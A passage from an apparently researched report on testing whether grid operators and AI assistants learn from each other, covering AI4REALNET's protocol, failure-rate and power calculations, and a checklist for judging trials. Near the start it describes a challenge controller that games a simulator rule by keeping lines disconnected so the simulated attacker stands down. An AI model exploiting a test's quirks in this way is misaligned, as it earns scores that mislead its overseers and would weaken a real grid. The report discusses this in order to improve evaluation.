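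Simulator results can also mislead, because a program can do well in the simulator without learning from anyone. For the project's 2026 challenge, developers entered programs that control a simulated 118-node grid without a human operator. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one that completed 189 of 208 test scenarios. The program has no learned decision rule. At each step, it calculates promising actions, simulates their effects over the next ten minutes and picks the best.

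The program's strategy relies partly on a rule specific to the challenge. A simulated opponent disconnects lines in each region, but it cancels an attack if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service, so the program deliberately keeps selected lines disconnected. Krame Kadurha and colleagues state that this works only because of the rule. On a real grid, disconnecting a line does not stop a storm from bringing down another, and it usually leaves the grid less able to withstand the next failure. An operator who trained with such an assistant could learn a habit that earns points in Grid2Op but weakens a real grid. Researchers should therefore have experienced operators review what the AI teaches, and test learners in a simulation with different rules for outages.

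### The protocol and its two campaigns

AI4REALNET set out its tests in a report, deliverable D4.1. According to the project's *Evaluation and test protocols*, two validation campaigns will produce all the results. The 62 indicators and 12 scenarios that CORDIS mentions cover the whole project, so only some concern the grid. The indicators fall into three groups: technical performance, robustness and safety, and the balance between the AI and the human.

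The third group matters most for co-learning. CORDIS and Leyli-abadi and colleagues name the following subjects for it:

- **Workload:** researchers will assess it in sessions with InteractiveAI.
- **Trust and acceptance:** these sessions also cover trust and user experience, and the framework adds whether operators find the AI acceptable.
- **Joint work:** the framework includes the quality of decisions and the division of tasks between operator and AI.
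- **Learning:** CORDIS mentions measures of co-learning, autonomy and long-term impacts.

Workload and trust are poor measures of learning. An operator's workload may fall because the operator has become more skilled, or because the AI now does the difficult part. Trust may rise because the AI has improved, or because its recommendations have started to match the operator's own views.

With two campaigns, researchers can compare the second with the first, but the comparison would measure learning only if the same operators took part in both and had worked with the AI in between. If the developers also improved the interface between the campaigns, researchers could not tell whether better results came from the operators, the AI or the new interface.

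The publications that CORDIS listed in May 2026 include no results from either campaign. RTE or TenneT may have held sessions in 2026 without publishing them yet, and the project still has several months to run. The available evidence therefore looks like this:

| Kind of evidence | Work | What it found or proposed | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured with people | GridOptions evaluation, partly funded by the project | Usability, trust and workload, but not learning | 8 |
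| Simulated | Soft-label imitation agent, reported by CORDIS | Outperformed deep reinforcement learning | None |
| Simulated | Controller by Krame Kadurha and colleagues | Completed 189 of 208 scenarios | None |
| Proposed | Learning functions by Hamouche and colleagues | Evaluation studies to follow | None |
| Planned | Two validation campaigns | No published results by May 2026 | Not reported |

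The GridOptions evaluation contains a small sign of human learning. The operators who skipped the substation drawings had learned the tool's fixed shortlist. Knowing the list saves time, but it is not the same as understanding the grid well enough to find a remedy outside it.

### What would prove co-learning

Researchers need to show that the operator improved, that the AI improved, and that their work together caused it. Better results from the pair are not enough. Suppose an operator and an AI each solve 20 unfamiliar overloads alone and another 20 together, before and after six practice sessions. A contingency analysis decides whether each solution is sound. The table shows three possible outcomes, all invented:

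| Overloads solved out of 20 | Before | After: both learned | After: only the AI learned | After: the operator lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 12 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| AI alone | 11 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Together | 14 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The operator and assistant together improve from 14 to 17 in every case. Testing them only together would show the same improvement whether the operator had learned a great deal or could no longer manage alone. Only the test without the assistant distinguishes the three outcomes for the operator.

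The test should take place both immediately after the last session and some weeks later, since people can remember a particular solution for a day or two without having learned anything general. It should also cover the separate skills that Hamouche and colleagues want to improve. Researchers could pause the simulation and ask which line is the most critical, why it is so heavily loaded and what will happen to it in the next half-hour. A single score for solved overloads would hide the fact that an operator might get better at the first question and worse at the third.

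#### Separating learning from practice

Six sessions in a simulator would probably improve most operators' results even without an AI, as practice did in PNNL's trial. Researchers therefore need a comparison group of operators who practise for the same amount of time with ordinary tools.

Experiments with small groups usually have everyone work both with and without the assistant. That is harder here because operators cannot unlearn what the assistant taught them before they start the sessions without it. An experiment could instead divide the subject matter. Half the operators would practise congestion in the east of the grid with the AI and congestion in the west with ordinary tools, and the others would do the reverse. Everyone would then solve new cases from both regions alone. If operators do better in the region they practised with the AI, the AI has probably taught them something.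 This design may underestimate the effect, because some of what operators learn in one region will help them in the other.

Testing whether the AI has learned is easier than testing whether the operator has, because researchers can keep a copy of the original software and run it on the same unfamiliar cases as the updated version. At the end of the experiment, they can also have operators work with both versions without knowing which is which. If operators perform equally well with the old version, the improvement came from the operators.

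#### Checking whether the AI has copied errors

An AI that learns from operators will learn their mistakes along with their expertise. Suppose a senior operator never splits substation East, because a switch there used to jam. The TSO replaced the switch last year, but the habit remains. After a few months, the AI ranks every plan involving East last. The operator sees fewer of these plans, accepts the AI's first proposal more often and reports trusting the AI more. Each acceptance then reinforces the AI's low ranking of those plans.

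Operators and the AI would agree often in such a trial even if the AI had only copied their habits, so agreement cannot be the measure of success. Researchers should judge the AI's plans by their effects on the grid and include cases in which splitting East is clearly the best remedy. If the original version finds that remedy and the updated one does not, the AI has copied the operators' habit of avoiding it. Operators who did not help to train the AI could then review the cases where the two versions disagree. Some of the updated version's changes will be sound, because operators also know things that a contingency analysis leaves out, such as the maintenance crew at North.

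Designers can limit the damage by always showing at least one good plan that goes against the learned preference. GridOptions already sorts its strategies by the substations they use, so it could keep the best plan for East on the list no matter how often the operator has rejected it. The list would be slightly less convenient, but the operator could find out that the switch now works.

Operators also differ and work in shifts, so an AI that has adapted to one operator may work poorly for the colleague who takes over. If it learns from all the operators together, it may adapt to an average that suits none of them. A trial should therefore test the updated AI with at least one operator whose choices it has not learned from.

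### The worry about lost skill

AI4REALNET's researchers recognise that an assistant could leave operators less capable. Leyli-abadi and colleagues name over-reliance and loss of skill as risks that designers should minimise. Hamouche and colleagues argue that when software only solves the problem, people learn by accident at best and may lose skill. Koster describes the same concern at TenneT, which aims to improve operators' abilities over time while the system learns from them.

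These are reasons for a design, but none of the three works measured operators' skill before and after they used an assistant. It is still plausible that operators would lose knowledge through lack of practice, as Marot and colleagues warned.

Railways face a related problem with self-driving trains. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) warns that as work shifts towards supervising automation, staff will be more exposed to boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. It also covers a Dutch simulation study, which found that workload increased for traffic and network controllers because information from the automated trains did not fit their existing systems and procedures. A standalone grid assistant that operators must compare with several other programs could likewise reduce their practice and add to their work.

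The project's two aims may also conflict, because co-learning requires operators to think through difficult cases and an assistant that reduces workload spares them that effort. The Human Assessment Module makes this conflict worse. If the system gives the AI more autonomy whenever an operator is under stress, the grid may be safer at the time, but the operator gets less practice under stress. After a year, the operator would have practised mostly easy cases and would still have to take over when the AI failed in a hard one.

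Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Few people would object if operators forgot how to compare 25 switching plans by hand, as long as the software did it reliably. But operators need to keep the skills that safety depends on when the assistant fails: noticing that a forecast is wrong, estimating what the next failure would do, and finding a safe remedy in time, even an expensive one. A test without the assistant should concentrate on these skills.

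TSOs can measure skill loss only if they know how well operators worked before they had the assistant. For the part of the grid that GridOptions already covers, TenneT would have needed to test its operators before introducing the tool. But if TenneT extends the tool to a larger area, operators could solve a set of simulated overloads in the added area before the extension and a comparable set every six months afterwards, always with the assistant switched off. These sessions would also give operators some of the practice they lose by using the assistant.

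## Deciding how many operators and scenarios a trial needs

The number of operators a trial needs depends on what the researchers want to show. One engineer was enough to discover that ACAT's location labels were hard to use. Eight operators, the whole user group of GridOptions, are probably too few to show that an assistant saves a minute per problem, and far too few to show that operators almost never make a dangerous mistake with it.

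### When nobody fails

None of the eight operators in TenneT's walkthrough failed a sub-task. Suppose they had been a random sample from a much larger group, in which a share *p* would fail at least one. The chance that all eight succeed is (1 − *p*)⁸. If *p* is 10%, that chance is 43%, so eight successes are only weak evidence against a 10% failure rate. If *p* is 31%, the chance is only 5%. Researchers could therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 31%.

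Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the general formula for *n* people and no failures:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| People tested, none of whom failed | Highest failure rate compatible with this (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Carter and Woolson warn medical researchers not to infer that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects. A popular shortcut for the upper confidence limit on risk, 3/*n*, does not work for such small groups. It gives 37.5% for eight people and 100% for three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30. That paper also advises readers to check how thoroughly a study looked for harm. TenneT's walkthrough, for instance, could not have revealed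 a poor choice of strategy.

The formula assumes the attempts are independent, but an operator who finds one screen confusing will probably struggle with the next one too. Putting all 88 attempts by the eight operators into the formula would lower the limit to about 3%, which is probably too low.

### Detecting a difference

Researchers can test whether an assistant helps by having each operator work with and without it, then averaging the individual differences. Suppose the assistant saves operators an average of 60 seconds per problem, but some save much more and others lose time, giving a standard deviation of 120 seconds (both figures are invented). The effect size, *d*, is 60/120 = 0.5.

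The power of a trial is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For the usual 5% threshold, the number of operators is roughly:

*n* = 7.85/*d*² + 2, rounded up

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. The results for *d* from 0.4 to 0.6 match the reference numbers that Brysbaert (2019) calculated for psychologists in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*

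| Effect size | Average saving in the example | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 48 seconds | 52 |
| 0.5 | 60 seconds | 34 |
| 0.6 | 72 seconds | 24 |
| 1.2 | 144 seconds | 8 |

A trial with eight operators would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the 60-second saving. Brysbaert treats an effect size of 0.4 as typical in psychology. A good grid assistant may have a larger effect, but expecting 1.2 is optimistic.

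Software for power calculations can recommend far fewer participants. In an example from Brysbaert, a popular program reports that eight people are enough to detect an effect of 0.4. The program divided the average difference between conditions by the spread of people's scores, which usually differs from the spread of the changes in each person's score between conditions. It also assumed a correlation of 0.95 between each person's scores under the two conditions. Correlations that high occur in well-run reaction-time experiments, where slow people are slow under both conditions and everyone gains about the same. They are unlikely with congestion problems that take ten minutes and have several solutions.

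Researchers often run a pilot to estimate the effect size, but Brysbaert considers pilots next to worthless for this purpose. In studies with about 20 participants that compared the vocabulary of older and younger adults, the effects ranged from −1.5 to 2.5, even though older adults seem to know more words. PNNL therefore can't use the ACAT completion times to work out how many engineers a larger trial would need. It would be better to ask control-room staff how much time the tool would have to save to be worth having, and plan the trial to detect a saving of that size.

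A non-significant result does not show that the assistant makes no difference. To show that an effect lies between −0.2 and 0.2, researchers would need 215 people, each working under both conditions, which is more operators than most control rooms could supply.

### More scenarios for the same operators

When no more operators are available, giving each one more scenarios helps at first, but the benefit soon levels off.

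Take a trial that estimates how often operators accept an assistant's advice. Eight operators make 12 decisions each, 96 in all. Some operators accept nearly everything and others are sceptical, so two decisions by the same person resemble each other more than two by different people. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance from 0 to 1. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the standard correction, the design effect, for *m* observations per group:

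design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

With 12 decisions per operator and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3. The 96 decisions therefore provide as much information as about 22 independent ones (96/4.3).

| Decisions per operator | Total from 8 operators | Worth in independent decisions (ICC 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 32 | 17 |
| 12 | 96 | 22 |
| 24 | 192 | 24 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 27 |

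Doubling the decisions per operator from 12 to 24 adds the equivalent of two independent decisions, while doubling the operators from 8 to 16 would add 22. If the operators accept 75% of the advice, treating the original 96 decisions as independent gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Correcting for the similarity between decisions by the same operator raises it to at least 18. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which everyone within a group is identical and measuring a second member adds no information.

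The ICC of 0.3 is an assumption, since none of the published grid trials reports one. In the repeated-measures experiments that Brysbaert reanalysed, it ranged from almost 0 to about 0.5. The 96 decisions would be equivalent to 46 independent decisions at an ICC of 0.1, but only 15 at 0.5.

When each operator works both with and without the assistant, they serve as their own baseline, so it no longer matters that some people are always slow. Giving each operator more problems also averages out luck, such as spotting the right substation immediately. In the experiments Brysbaert reanalysed, the average effect size was 0.24 with one observation per condition and 0.76 with all the observations. But some of those experiments used dozens of observations per condition, mostly of responses that take about a second.

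Giving each operator more problems does not average out real differences in how much the assistant helps each person. Suppose the assistant saves 60 seconds on average, the true savings vary between operators with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 200 seconds to each pair of problems. With one pair per operator, the trial needs about 98 operators. With four pairs it needs 32, and with 16 pairs it needs 16. Even with unlimited problems it would need ten operators, and GridOptions has only eight users.

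The problems are a sample too. If all eight operators face the same false forecast, the trial measures only how they respond to that forecast, and another error might be much easier to spot. Researchers who can fit in 12 problems should therefore make them as varied as possible. Having few operators limits a trial in the same way. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* reports eight recorded sessions but only three operators, who had less than one, 15 and nearly 30 years of experience. Its researchers acknowledge that three people are too few for comparing levels of expertise.

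### When the sample is the whole user group

Confidence limits such as the 31% are estimates for a larger group from which the participants were drawn. TenneT tested everyone who used GridOptions at the time, so the finding that four of the eight needed some help on those tasks covers all the users and needs no confidence limits. If the eight had been a random sample of all European operators, the confidence interval for the share needing help would have been 16% to 84%.

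*Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime reports. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but the same answer from only 10% is much weaker evidence of that.

This advantage disappears quickly when some users are missing. Suppose TenneT had drawn three of the eight at random and none had needed help. If four of the eight would have needed it, 4 of the 56 possible draws would still have included none of them. That is a 7% chance, so the result would not rule out, at 95% confidence, that half the group needed help. The three operators who rated workload and usability were not even drawn at random.

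Testing everyone still leaves other kinds of uncertainty. An operator might answer differently after a bad night shift. The tasks covered a small part of what can happen on a grid and left out more stressful situations that could change the results. The group did not include future hires or anyone at RTE or Elia. TenneT can use the results to decide what to fix for its current staff, but another company would need its own test before buying the tool, and the results don't show how operators would use it in an emergency.

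### Getting more evidence, and what it costs

Several TSOs could run the same trial. Five companies with eight operators each would supply 40, more than the 34 needed for an effect of 0.5. But colleagues share training, procedures and a grid, so their results cluster, as one person's decisions do. With an ICC of 0.1 within each company, 40 operators would estimate an average about as precisely as 24 unrelated ones. The companies would also have to agree on scenarios. A common test grid would require every operator to learn unfamiliar substations first, while problems on the companies' own grids would differ in difficulty. AI4REALNET's shared protocol could reduce some of that work.

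Students are much easier to recruit than operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had too little access to trained reactor operators, so it worked with the University of Central Florida to test students on simplified versions of the tasks and control-room screens. According to *Novices as models of expert operators*, this approach placed comparable mental demands on students and experts in three experiments. Students could therefore help identify screens that overload people.

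Students are less suitable for other questions. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* used 23 male students, about 20 years old on average, in place of licensed nuclear operators. It acknowledges that their fitness and nervous-system responses differ fundamentally from those of professionals, which is a problem for any trial that infers workload from heartbeats. Students and professionals are also likely to over-rely on AI to different degrees, as inexperienced and experienced radiologists did. Trainee operators would be better because they are learning the same grid and need simulator sessions anyway.

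Even a trial with many students can have too few in each group. The formaldehyde-plant trial by Amazu and colleagues had 92 volunteers, but only 23 per group. A comparison of two groups that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.85 or larger (Cohen's d). For an effect of 0.4, Brysbaert calculates that a trial needs 100 people per group.

Researchers can also treat each operator as a separate experiment. They write pairs of equally hard problems and toss a coin to decide which problem in each pair the operator solves with the assistant. If the assistant makes no difference, the operator should do better with it in about half the pairs. With 20 pairs, doing better with it in 15 would be statistically significant. If the operator's true rate of doing better with the assistant is 80%, the experiment has about an 80% chance of reaching that threshold.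 At ten minutes a problem, the 40 problems take nearly seven hours, spread over several shifts.

Smith and Little (2018) defend this approach in *Small is beautiful*, arguing that larger samples do not fix vague measures or poorly controlled experiments, and that each additional person studied in depth replicates the whole experiment. Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and vision researchers often publish results from two or three people. Normand (2016), in *Less Is More*, also blames many of psychology's problems on the field's habit of comparing groups.

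Their best examples come from tasks with precise measurements, and in vision research people also tend to differ little from one another. Grid operators may differ a lot, and what they learn from the assistant carries over into the problems they solve without it. Still, Brysbaert, who otherwise argues for large samples, suggests combining single-person experiments when the population is small. If the assistant clearly helped each of eight randomly chosen operators, the formula for zero failures would apply in reverse, and researchers could be 95% confident that it helps at least 69% of comparable operators.

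After deployment, logging the assistant's advice and the operators' actions takes almost none of the operators' time. A log can also capture events too rare for a trial. If an assistant's plans are unsound on 2% of days, a year's log will contain about seven such days without anyone planting an error. Drug regulators rely on similar evidence because some side effects appear only after a drug goes on sale. However, somebody has to judge afterwards whether each plan was sound, and operators have to agree to the logging. A log also lacks a comparison unless the TSO introduces the assistant at one control desk at a time, in random order, and records how the desks still without it perform.

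### What a small study can establish

Small studies are good at finding design faults. If a fault would affect half of all operators, the chance that at least one of three participants runs into it is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. With eight participants it is over 99%. ACAT's node numbers would have bothered almost any operator, so a single participant was enough to reveal the problem. If a fault affects only one operator in ten, a study with eight participants would miss it 43% of the time.

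A small study can also refute a claim of safety. If a developer claims that operators always notice when a plan relies on a false forecast, one operator who carries out such a plan disproves the claim. If the developer claims that operators miss only one in 1,000 such plans, a single miss among eight operators is still strong evidence against it, because it would happen less than 1% of the time. It would not be strong evidence against a claim of one in 20, since at that rate a group of eight would include at least one miss about a third of the time. A miss counts only if the operator had the information needed to notice the error.

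Large benefits can show up in small samples too. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* found that small psychology studies with large effects replicated more often than large studies with small effects. But with eight operators, a difference is significant only if the measured effect is at least 0.84. If the true effect is 0.4, every significant result will exaggerate it at least twofold. A large effect is more convincing if nearly all the operators show it and a second group does too.

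### A checklist for judging a published trial

- **People:** Were they working operators, trainees, engineers or students, and how many potential users did the researchers leave out?
- **Selection:** Did the researchers choose participants who already did well with the tool?
- **Comparison:** Did the same people, or a similar group, solve equally hard problems without the assistant?
- **Order:** Could practice or memory explain the difference?
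- **Wrong advice:** Did the assistant make any mistakes that the operators could have noticed?
- **Counting:** Does the analysis treat many decisions by one person as if they came from many people?
- **Uncertainty:** Does the paper give a confidence interval and each operator's results? If nobody failed, what does 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) give?
- **Scope:** Do the conclusions extend to companies, staff or emergencies that the trial did not cover?
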